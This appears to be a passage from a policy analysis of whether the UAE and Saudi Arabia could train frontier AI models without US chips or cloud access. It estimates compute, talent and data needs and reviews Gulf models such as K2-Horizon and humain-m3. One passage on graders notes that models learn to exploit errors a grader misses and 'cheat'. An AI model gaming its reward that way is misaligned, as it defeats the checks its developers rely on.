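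In the newest published breakdown, Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending before listing their shares. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research and development compute from late 2024 to late 2025, and 12.3 per cent of the $216 million that Z.ai spent from mid-2024 to mid-2025. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent without its video models, but Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound because they could not remove the research on those models from the total.

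*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had given a much lower estimate, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based on evidence about GPT-3 and other models of that period. Dividing total spending by spending on final runs gives 4.4 times at MiniMax, 8 times at Z.ai and about 10 times at OpenAI. These newer ratios overstate the cost of one model, because a year's research also helps with later models. They also measure money rather than FLOP, and experiments usually have lower utilisation than a final run.

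A Gulf lab could skip some of this work because others have already done it. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, and MiniMax did, but Z.ai didn't. At MiniMax's ratio of experiments to final runs, a 100-day run on 35,000 GB300s would come with another 340 days of experiments on the same chips. The experiments would take about 940 days at OpenAI's ratio and 20 to 300 days at the ratios from Cottier and colleagues.

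The state could do much of this work on scattered chips that are of little use for the final run, because small experiments and synthetic data don't need one large cluster. Du's clusters together have about a fifth of the computing speed of 35,000 GB300s, so they could do only a small part of the work in a year if MiniMax's ratio applied. The state would probably have to run experiments on its main cluster for many months or accept a less tested design.

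Skipping the experiments is risky. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements the other labs had found through experiments.

Post-training has also become a larger part of the work. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning then made extra post-training unusually valuable, and Epoch estimated that they could cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. This helps a state with few chips, but post-training is slow for the amount of compute it uses because reinforcement learning runs chips at low utilisation.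 Post-training with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 35,000 GB300s 19 days at 35 per cent utilisation and 66 days at 10 per cent.

### A fixed stock against a growing frontier

If the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, a fixed stock of chips would soon be too small after a supply cutoff. A cluster that could do a frontier run in 100 days now would need 500 days to do next year's and nearly seven years to do the following year's. The 35,000 GB300s could do about half of a Grok 4 run in 100 days. If the trend has continued since Grok 4, they could do about 5 per cent of a frontier run in that time now, and about 1 per cent at the end of 2027.

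Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in compute affects capability, which they measured by the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. In their model, capability grows in proportion to the growth in compute for training and experiments. If compute grows half as fast, so does capability, and a lab whose compute stopped growing would eventually stop improving. They tested one prediction on two families of open-weight models, and the results fitted reasonably well, but they don't consider the evidence decisive. Their model is probably too pessimistic for a Gulf lab, because in it better methods come only from using compute for experiments, and a Gulf lab could also use methods that other labs publish.

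Growth in frontier training runs may slow. Epoch AI has estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it, and expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for only another one to two years. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in frontier runs slowed to that rate, the cluster in the 100-day example would need 250 days to match the frontier after one year and 625 days after two.

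## What models have the UAE and Saudi Arabia trained themselves?

The UAE has trained large language models from scratch since 2023. Its best, the largest K2-Horizon model, was probably six to nine months behind the frontier on programming and office tasks when it came out in September 2026, and further behind on hard science. Saudi Arabia's own models are smaller, and the strongest model it has announced this year came from MiniMax, a Chinese company. Based on published sizes and token counts, none of these Gulf models took more than about 1 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4.

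### Starting from scratch or from someone else's weights

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and does all the pre-training, while one who builds on an open-weight model skips most of it. Governments and companies call both kinds of project "sovereign" AI, so readers can learn little from the label about who did the pre-training.

Developers usually publish a model's parameter count and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it was trained on, which together give a rough estimate of training compute. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count toward the estimate.

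The table applies this rule to the main Gulf models. On the same scale, GPT-4 took about 2.1 and Grok 4 about 50.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Starting point | Pre-training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | Scratch | 0.38 |
| Jais | Inception (G42), MBZUAI and Cerebras | 2023 | 13 billion | 0.4 trillion | Scratch | 0.003 |
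| Falcon2-11B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2024 | 11 billion | 5 trillion | Scratch | 0.03 |
| ALLaM 7B | SDAIA | 2024 | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | Scratch | 0.02 |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI | 2025 | 32 billion | Post-training only | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | None of its own |
| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI | 2026 | 32 billion | 22 trillion | Scratch | 0.43 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI | 2026 | 375 billion, 23 billion active | 15.1 trillion | Scratch | 0.21 |
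| humain-m3 | MiniMax, for Humain | 2026 | 428 billion, 23 billion active | Over 1 trillion, in Arabic | MiniMax M3 | 0.014 added |

### Falcon and Jais

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, came closest to the frontier in 2023. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes models of 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text. It calls the Falcon-180B training run the largest openly documented to date, and ranks the model among the three best in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. In TII's own tests, Falcon-180B nearly matched PaLM 2 Large, which Google had released about four months earlier. GPT-4 was well ahead and, by the figures above, took five or six times as much compute to train as Falcon-180B.

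TII wrote much of its own training software but rented the chips, up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s, from Amazon's cloud. Losing that service in 2023 would have left TII with its engineers and code but no chips to train on.

TII then turned to smaller models. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes an 11-billion-parameter model and a version that also accepts images, both under a permissive licence. The largest model in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters. Models of this size are cheap to run and useful to many more people than Falcon-180B was, but training them gave TII little further practice with very large models.

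Jais is an Arabic and English model that Inception, a G42 company, developed with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and Cerebras. They trained the first version from scratch in 2023 on about 395 billion tokens, 116 billion of them Arabic, using the Cerebras supercomputer in California that G42 had paid for. In 2024 Inception also released a 70-billion-parameter Jais, which was adapted from Meta's Llama 2 through further training in Arabic. Jais 2, released in December 2025, also has 70 billion parameters but was trained from scratch, so "Jais 70B" could refer to either model.

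### K2, from a Chinese base to its own

The strongest Emirati models now come from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, which the university set up in May 2025. According to tbreak, it works from Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) say in *K2-Think* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model matched or beat much larger ones, including DeepSeek v3.1, particularly in mathematics. They credit long post-training, in which the model learned to write out its reasoning, and extra computation when it answers. They built it on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so K2 Think showed that the institute could do post-training well, but not whether it could do pre-training.

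The institute soon replaced the Chinese base model with one of its own. According to Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*, K2 Think V2 has 70 billion parameters and is built on K2-V2, which the institute pre-trained itself. The university announced K2 Think V2 jointly with G42 and Cerebras.

K2-Horizon followed on 3 September 2026. It is a set of six models, from 0.9 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 375 billion. MBZUAI (2026) calls them the largest fully open AI models in history, meaning that anyone can have the data and code as well as the weights. At first the model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, offered only the finished weights, with the rest to come. By November the institute's technical paper, *K2-Horizon* (2026), listed 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the logs of 58 training runs. Outsiders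 can follow each model from its random starting numbers to the finished version, so there is little reason to doubt that the institute trained them from scratch.

The paper describes the training of the 375-billion-parameter flagship in three stages:

1. **Pre-training** on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. This took most of the compute.
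2. **Mid-training** on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including records of AI agents at work. In this stage the engineers raised the amount of text the model can consider at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.
3. **Post-training**, which took about 13 days. The engineers made five copies of the model and used reinforcement learning to train each in a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. They then merged the five sets of weights into one model and trained it further on worked examples.

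Pre-training the flagship took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.21 in the table's units. The 32-billion-parameter model took twice as much, because it uses all of its parameters for every token and was trained on more text. All six models together, including mid-training, took about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of the GPT-4 figure. This total excludes the experiments and the compute used to generate synthetic data.

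Both countries already have enough chips for a run of this size. At 35 per cent utilisation, the cluster that du runs with NextGenAI could repeat the flagship's pre-training in about five days, and KAUST's Shaheen III could do it in under a month. Mixtures of experts often use chips less efficiently, so these times might double. Even then, the Saudi government could have trained a similar model on chips it already controls if it had had the team and the data.

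### How much of K2-Horizon is borrowed?

The institute trained its models from scratch but relied heavily on other developers' published work. Three of the smaller models take their dimensions from Alibaba's Qwen3 models of similar size, and the two mixture-of-experts models follow a DeepSeek design. This is normal in the field, and published designs would still be available after a break.

AI models wrote about 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens, and a model trained on such synthetic text picks up some of the abilities of the model that wrote it. If stronger foreign open-weight models wrote much of this text, part of K2-Horizon's quality comes from their developers' training runs, which the compute figure above doesn't include. The same applies to the smallest model, which learned partly by copying several "teacher" models.

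A cutoff would not take this resource away either. A lab could keep using weights it has already downloaded to write training data for as long as it liked, though the models would become outdated. A lab that learns mainly from other developers' released models will tend to be a few months behind those developers, and it cannot use this method to gain abilities that no released model has.

### ALLaM and humain-m3

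The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, developed ALLaM before Humain existed, and Humain later took it over. In a 2024 paper, SDAIA's researchers described making versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters by continuing to train Llama 2 on Arabic and English text. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch, on 4 trillion tokens of English and then 1.2 trillion of mixed Arabic and English. They started with English because English text is much more plentiful, and they found that the model kept its English abilities while it learned Arabic.

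Humain's flagship model is now a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM, which runs its consumer chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain had "trained and launched" ALLaM, but that wording could also describe a model built on someone else's weights. It is unclear whether the 34-billion version was trained from scratch, and there are no public checkpoints like K2-Horizon's to settle the question.

Humain's most capable announced model is humain-m3, which came out on the same day as K2-Horizon. According to Humain's press release (2026), Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it. MiniMax continued pre-training its own M3 model on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. Humain released a preview and planned to publish the weights under MiniMax's licence after safety training.

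Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026) gives humain-m3 an average of 89.37 per cent on seven public Arabic tests, against 87.34 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 87.30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The original M3 scored 9.03 points lower than humain-m3, so it was seven points behind Opus 5 before the Arabic training. Humain published these scores itself, and a two-point lead over Opus 5 is small for an average of seven tests. But the improvement over M3 is probably too large to be explained by which tests Humain chose.

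With 23 billion active parameters and a trillion tokens, the extra training comes to only about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which Shaheen III could in theory do in roughly two days, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain why Humain went to MiniMax. MiniMax already had the training code for M3 and people who had used it, and it had the Arabic version ready about three months after M3 came out. Buying the work was probably the quickest way to get a good Arabic model, and a company with customers might reasonably do that even if it had a strong training team. But it gave Saudi Arabia less training experience than training a weaker model in Riyadh would have.

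Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents the MiniMax deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships. Those ties could hurt Humain, because its American chips depend on licences that BIS can revoke.

### The three-trillion-parameter model

In the autumn of 2026, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised that "the world's largest open-weight model", with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. He said that Saudis had built the software and the inference service and were operating the infrastructure, but he did not say that they had trained the model. He said "we are bringing a state-of-the-art model", and the Arab News report does not name it.

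The description fits Kimi K3 best. Moonshot announced it in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and its product site, Kimi, calls it the first open model of the "3T-class". Moonshot also calls it the largest open-weight model in the world, which is how Amin described his. The main alternative is a model from MiniMax, which already works for Humain. Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* says that MiniMax was developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model for release as early as the third quarter of 2026. A less likely source is the American developer Reflection AI. Humain agreed in September to host its open-weight models, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026).

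I think it is probably Kimi K3. If it is either of the first two, a Chinese company trained the model and Humain will run it. That would add a lot to what Saudi Arabia can use but almost nothing to its ability to train models.

Running the model doesn't require a large cluster either. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so ten could hold the weights and one rack of 72 could hold several copies. Serving many customers at once would take far more chips, but a successful launch on 15 December would not show that Humain's 6,000 B300s are running.

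Hosting the weights at home does protect against losing access to a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. Worldwide service resumed only in July, after an interruption of less than three weeks. Wallstreetcn gives this as an example of why governments want models they can run themselves. The interruption would not have affected a Saudi ministry running Kimi K3 on Saudi machines.

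### How far behind the frontier?

K2-Horizon's flagship is the best model that either country is known to have trained. The institute compared it with four open-weight models from around the same time: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. Although it is smaller than most of them, it came first or second on most tests of programming and agentic work (tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps). It beat all four on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, with a score of 65.3. It also beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model, and came close to another, GPT-5.6 Luna.

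Its main weakness is expert-level science, where it did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, and on CritPt, which tests research-level physics. The comparison with OpenAI is also less impressive than it sounds, because it used Terra and Luna rather than GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that other evaluators compared with the best models that summer. The institute also chose and ran the tests itself.

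I measure the gap in months because a single gap in points would hide this unevenness. K2-Horizon is level with open-weight models about three months older, such as MiniMax M3, which came out around June 2026. Those models trailed the best closed ones. According to Reuters, Western analysts had thought Chinese models were at least six months behind until GLM-5.2 scored close to the leading American models. If open-weight models were three to six months behind the best closed ones, K2-Horizon was six to nine months behind the frontier on agentic work in September. I would put it nearer nine, because developers tend to report the tests that suit them. The lag in science is longer, but the published comparisons don't show by how much.

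The gap in compute is much wider. Grok 4 took more than 200 times as much compute as the flagship's pre-training. Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier runs grew fivefold a year, so a 200-fold gap equals more than three years of growth. Both estimates can be right because followers can skip much of the research and train on text from existing models.

This supports Sastry and colleagues' view that data and algorithms spread easily, since a team with published methods and a modest cluster has got close. But the UAE's models have used a smaller fraction of the compute of frontier models since 2023. Falcon-180B took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, while K2-Horizon's flagship took less than half of 1 per cent of Grok 4's. It also took less compute than Falcon-180B had three years earlier. Its quality shows how much training methods have improved, and most of those methods came from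 outside the UAE.

### What these teams have practised

The K2 team has at least one skill that a frontier run needs, which is using small training runs to predict how a large one will go. Testing several settings at full size is too expensive, so engineers test them on small models and extrapolate. The team fitted a rule for how the learning rate (how far the software adjusts the parameters at each step) should change with model size. It then trained four models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens. After adjusting for size, the team found that the models' errors fell along nearly identical curves, so the rule held over nearly a tenfold range. It chose the mixture of training data the same way, by predicting scores at full scale rather than relying on small tests.

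The team also gets strong results from little compute. Its 36-billion-parameter mixture of experts uses about 5 billion parameters per token, one-seventh as many as the ordinary 32-billion model. Both were trained on the same data, and the mixture matched the 32-billion model or came within a few points of it on every test. The 7-billion model beat most others of its size. A state with a fixed stock of chips would need this efficiency more than a lab that could buy more chips.

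The open release also helps Saudi Arabia, because Humain can download the K2-Horizon data and training code under licences that allow commercial use. A Saudi team that wanted to learn pre-training could retrain one of the smaller models and check its results against the saved checkpoints at each stage, which is a much better exercise than most new labs have had. But the team would only be learning to train at a scale of around 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

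The experience that the UAE and Saudi Arabia lack is mostly in training on very large clusters. About 4,000 H100s could finish the flagship's pre-training in under three weeks at 35 per cent utilisation, so the project did not need tens of thousands of chips. No published account of Falcon, Jais, K2 or ALLaM describes a cluster close to the 100,000 GPUs on which Meta's engineers learned to handle constant failures.

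Reinforcement learning is a second gap. K2-Horizon's flagship had less than five days of it, counting only the longest sequence of stages that had to run one after another. That improved the model in five chosen areas, but the leading labs now put much of their work into this stage, using tasks and methods they don't publish. Training on a released model's answers can partly substitute for that work, but a lab that wants to match the frontier rather than follow it would have to develop the rest itself.

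TII rented its chips from an American cloud company, and G42 trained the first Jais in California. If the K2-Horizon cluster was also abroad, a break with Washington would leave Abu Dhabi with the code, the data and some of the staff, and the remaining staff would have to set up again on du's machines or G42's. The project could also lose engineers who live near the institute's offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, since they could leave it without having to move.

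## What do they lack besides chips, and how quickly could they get it?

The scarcest input is people who have led a frontier training run. Neither state is known to employ a team of them, and hiring is the only way to get one within a year. The next scarcest inputs are tasks and graders for post-training, then engineers who have worked on very large clusters. In *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026), Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the two big constraints on building a frontier model are compute and scientists with the know-how.

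The table gives estimates for each input. The times can overlap, and the last column assumes that the state prepared nothing in advance.

| Input | What the Gulf has | What is missing | Time to obtain now | Time after a service cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who have led frontier runs | Teams with experience of much smaller runs | A core of perhaps 20 to 50 people | 6–12 months | 12–24 months |
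| Cluster engineers | Staff at du, Core42, KAUST and Humain | Practice with tens of thousands of chips on one job | 3–9 months | 6–12 months |
| Pre-training data | Public web text and K2-Horizon's published data | Tens of trillions more tokens, some of them licensed | 2–4 months | 3–6 months |
| Post-training environments and graders | Public sets and contracts with vendors | Many thousands of tasks with reliable scoring | 6–12 months | 12 months or more |
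| Unpublished methods | Other developers' published recipes | The leaders' current methods | Arrive with hired staff | About a year behind the leaders |

### Many AI workers, few with the right experience

The UAE has 0.7 per cent of the world's about three million AI professionals and Saudi Arabia has 0.4 per cent, according to *UAE ranks first for AI talent density in Middle East* (Ibrahim, 2025). That is roughly 21,000 people in the UAE and 12,000 in Saudi Arabia. The United States has 32.6 per cent and mainland China has 24.4 per cent, according to Gulf Today's *UAE among top 20 countries attracting AI talent globally* (2025), which uses the same index.

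These totals are a poor guide to training capacity, because most AI professionals have never trained a large model. Ibrahim reports that technical research and development experts make up 32.6 per cent of the world total. At that rate, the UAE would have about 6,800 and Saudi Arabia about 3,900. But Gulf Today gives the same percentage for the American share, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

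Hundreds of people can be enough to build a frontier model. DeepSeek credited about 200 on V3, and Meta more than 500 on Llama 3. Far fewer decide what goes into the main training run and what to do when it fails. The UAE has enough AI workers for a project of that size but few, if any, who have made those decisions for a frontier model. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) reports that the country ranks 22nd of 24 on AI talent concentration in a Stanford index and isn't in the top tier of AI engineering pools. Google, which runs training programmes with the Emirati government, paid for the report. The UAE does better in research, ranking 14th in 2025 by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

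Gulf News' *UAE records world's highest increase in AI talent concentration over six years* reports that the UAE's concentration of AI talent rose 121 per cent between 2019 and 2025, which fits a low ranking if the country started from very little. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) puts the net inflow at 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members, against 1.22 in the United States. The Gulf also faces less competition from America than it used to, since the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford figures quoted in Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

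Local training is slower. MBZUAI has recently produced roughly a hundred master's and doctoral graduates a year, and its president, Eric Xing, says 80 per cent of graduates stay in the UAE (Semafor, *Life returning to normal at Abu Dhabi AI university, president says*, 2026). That adds about 80 people a year, most of whom have never worked on a large training run. Saudi Arabia has announced a programme to train 100,000 specialists by 2030 (Zalayat, *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, 2026), but most such courses teach people to use AI or build products with it. Humain's new school, for example, will have about 1,500 places a year, and Arab News describes courses for executives, non-technical staff and students as well as engineers. A doctorate takes four years or more, so neither state could fix a sudden shortage by training its own researchers.

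### What it would cost to hire them

Emirati salaries compete with Silicon Valley's, according to Ray and colleagues. A specialist quoted in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia accelerates AI push with HUMAIN at the helm* says Saudi Arabia pays AI experts 20 per cent more than the world average, but that average is far below what a frontier lab pays.

Hiring staff from frontier labs is very expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Thirty people at that price would cost $3 billion, the amount Humain invested in xAI. Zalayat puts the combined sovereign wealth of the three richest Gulf states at about $3.5 trillion, so they could afford such a team several times over.

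The Gulf states may find it harder to offer researchers chips than money. Researchers at a frontier lab want to test their ideas at scale, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using an estimated 20 times the computing power of Humain's original allowance. Amin told Martin that all his capacity is sold before it is deployed, so a researcher who moved to Riyadh for the money might wait months for a cluster. To recruit seriously, a government would first need to reserve chips for research, which neither state has publicly done on a large scale.

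Keeping staff is a separate problem. The 2023 Falcon paper had fourteen authors. By early 2024, three of them had founded Adaptive ML, a start-up with offices in Paris and New York, and another had joined the AI company Hugging Face. TII had trained one of the best open models in the world, then lost a good part of the small team that knew how to do it. To keep a frontier team, a state needs to offer it more than one interesting project.

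Cluster engineers are easier to find. At the failure rate Meta reported, 35,000 chips in servers of eight would have about ten interruptions a day, or about thirty if GB300s fail three times as often. Five engineers on duty day and night could handle that many. Covering those shifts would take at least 21 people working 40-hour weeks, or about 25 allowing for holidays and sickness. Du and Core42 already employ people who do similar work on smaller clusters. Those engineers would mainly need a few months on a large machine, including some failed runs.

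### Who would leave?

Zalayat warned in January 2026 that the Gulf's reliance on imported experts exposed its AI industry to abandonment in a crisis. The Iran war tested this within weeks. Expatriates make up 89 per cent of the UAE's population, and many Westerners tried to leave in the first days (Rao, 2026, *Iran strikes on Gulf countries dent safe-haven reputation*). *Tarihin en büyük beyaz yaka göçü*, published in the Turkish newspaper Sabah in the first week, estimated without naming a source that 50,000 to 150,000 foreign workers had left the UAE or were trying to. If all of them were among Dubai's 700,000 to 1 million professionals, they would make up 5 to 21 per cent of that group. Nvidia temporarily closed its Dubai office, and Amazon's staff worked remotely.

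Most people then stayed or came back. Semafor reported that some MBZUAI students left for a few weeks and returned. In May the government was still studying tax relief to attract professionals who had left, according to The New Arab's *Dubai economic model under strain as Iran war shakes confidence* (2026). Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026) reported that foreign workers across the Gulf had largely stayed put by late August. But as that title suggests, they may have stayed because they had no better option, and experienced AI researchers have excellent options. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* predicts a gradual loss of expatriate executives and engineers as they reconsider the risks.

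A break with Washington could also make it illegal for some staff to stay in their jobs. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence before any "US person" could support advanced chip production at certain Chinese plants. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, so an Indian engineer with a green card counts. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. No such published rule covers ordinary AI work in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. But BIS could write one quickly, or the US Treasury could put G42 or Humain on its sanctions list, which would bar Americans from working for that company anywhere.

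Such a rule would hit the most valuable staff hardest. Most people with frontier experience gained it at American labs, and many are US citizens or permanent residents.

| Staff | Supply cutoff | Service cutoff | Hostile break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of American vendors and cloud companies | Stay | Leave | Leave |
| US citizens and permanent residents at Gulf labs | Stay | Most leave, all if Washington bars them | Leave |
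| MBZUAI's laboratory in Sunnyvale, California | Keeps working | Lost | Lost |
| MBZUAI's laboratory in Paris | Keeps working | Probably keeps working | Depends on France |
| Other foreign staff in the Gulf | Stay | Mostly stay | Many leave if they expect fighting |
| Emirati and Saudi citizens | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The Sunnyvale row matters for the UAE's strongest team. MBZUAI created the Sunnyvale laboratory to connect with California's researchers and companies (MBZUAI, 2025), and its *About the Institute of Foundation Models* places the institute's headquarters in Abu Dhabi. The university hasn't published how many of the K2 staff work at each site. If most of the people who ran the pre-training are in California, the UAE could lose them suddenly.

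Saudi Arabia has a weaker team but might keep more of it. Foreigners made up about 42 per cent of its population in the 2022 census, less than half the Emirati share. Amin's claim that Saudis built and operate Humain's systems also suggests this, although it is the company's own account.

After a service cutoff, the most likely replacements would come from China, whose labs have trained models close to the frontier and whose citizens American law can't easily reach. MiniMax already works for Humain. The recruits would probably need Beijing's tolerance. Hiring them would end any hope of getting American chips again, but that would matter little to a state that had already lost them.

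### How much have published recipes replaced?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but can't fully write down. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins found that no laboratory trying to copy a new type of laser had succeeded using published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had spent time with people who already had a working one. In AI training, tacit knowledge includes being able to judge from an error curve whether a run will recover or needs restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

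AI training recipes are easier to transfer than laser designs because software can be copied exactly. With the K2-Horizon release, a new team can run the same code on the same data and compare its results with the original at every stage. Meta has also published its methods for tracing faulty servers. In 2022, a new team would have had to work out much of this for itself.

Secret training methods can spread quickly, as happened with reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a recipe for training such models. In this recipe, the model learns from automatically checked answers to mathematics and programming problems. MBZUAI released an Emirati reasoning model, K2 Think, eight months after that, in September 2025. This timeline makes the UAE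 look somewhat more capable than it is, because K2 Think started from Alibaba's weights and independent researchers said its performance was overstated, according to DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026).

A state that wants a good model can tolerate a year's delay, but one that wants a frontier model can't, because the leaders will have advanced further by then. Relying on published work also requires other people to keep publishing. Many of the most useful recipes and weights now come from China, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future generations of its companies' models.

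Published accounts also tend to leave out the designs that failed and the reasons for dropping them, and they include little about reinforcement learning at the scale the leading labs now use. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be nearly 500 times larger than the pre-training of K2-Horizon's flagship, and no fully documented open project has been near that size. Published recipes probably replace most of the tacit knowledge a competent team would otherwise need at K2-Horizon's scale. At frontier scale, they would help the team avoid well-known mistakes, but it would still have to learn the rest by trial and error or hire someone who already has.

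Amin's account of ALLaM suggests the Saudi team has a long way to go. He told Martin that the project taught his staff how the Transformer architecture works, which is textbook knowledge, and that it used about 4,000 GPUs, a small cluster by current standards.

### Data is the easier half

Pre-training text is largely a solved problem up to a certain size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, total compute is roughly 6 × 20 × the number of parameters squared. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore train a model with about 2.9 trillion active parameters on 58 trillion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon run used 22 trillion, so another 36 trillion would be needed.

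Developers often prefer a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, but a smaller model trained with the same compute uses more text. With 500 billion active parameters, the same run would use about 330 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, so no lab could fill such a run with unrepeated human text alone. The leading labs also face this limit, and they deal with it by repeating text, generating synthetic data and moving compute into post-training.

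A Gulf lab could do the same. If each chip generated 3,000 tokens a second using an open-weight model, Humain's 6,000 B300s would need about 23 days to generate 36 trillion tokens. The web text is public, and a prudent state would store a copy at home before any break. Cleaning it, removing duplicates and choosing the data mixture would take a few months with published tools.

Data from chatbot users would remain out of reach. OpenAI and Anthropic see what millions of people ask for, where their models fail and which answers users accept. Neither Gulf state has a chatbot with comparable traffic. Licensed books and journals are easier to get, since publishers will sell to any buyer who can pay, although American publishers might not after a break with the United States.

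### Environments and graders

Post-training inputs, such as environments and graders, are harder to copy because the leading labs keep them private. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a company's accounts, in which the model attempts a task over many steps. A grader scores the attempt, and may be a program that tests the code, another AI model or a human expert.

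Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, so if a grader misses an error, the model learns to make it. Building good graders therefore takes both subject specialists and engineers who have seen models cheat. It is also expensive. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year.

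The Gulf teams have done this on a modest scale. K2-Horizon's flagship was trained in five areas, so the institute had environments or graded questions for each. Humain has partnered with Turing, a Californian company, on model evaluation and fine-tuning, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN and Turing announce strategic partnership*. The two companies are also building a marketplace of AI agents for jobs such as payroll, procurement and legal work. The marketplace could supply realistic tasks, but a service cutoff would force Turing to withdraw.

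Both governments also own companies in oil, aviation, banking and health that have records of real tasks and staff who know the right answers. A Gulf lab could turn those records into training environments that no American lab has. Building a broad set would take at least six months, or longer if the engineers had never done it before, and the set would be strongest in Arabic and local industries. For programming and mathematics, where competition is fiercest, the lab would start with public sets that other labs have already trained on.

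### What a stake in a frontier lab buys

Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI before xAI became part of SpaceX. These investments bring financial returns and access to senior people, and may help persuade a lab to rent computing power in the Gulf. They don't give the investors model weights, training code or staff.

American law discourages even the milder forms of transfer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a minority stake in a company with critical technology if the foreign investor gets a board seat or access to non-public technical information. Investors who want to avoid a long review usually give up both. Microsoft has a seat on G42's board, so it probably knows more about G42's plans than MGX knows about OpenAI's.

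Humain is trying to get more from its next investments. Its planned $10 billion venture fund will back only firms that use Saudi data centres or establish a workforce in the kingdom, according to Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026). A start-up could meet the condition by renting chips in Riyadh, which would add revenue but no know-how. A local workforce is more likely to build know-how, provided the staff train models rather than sell them.

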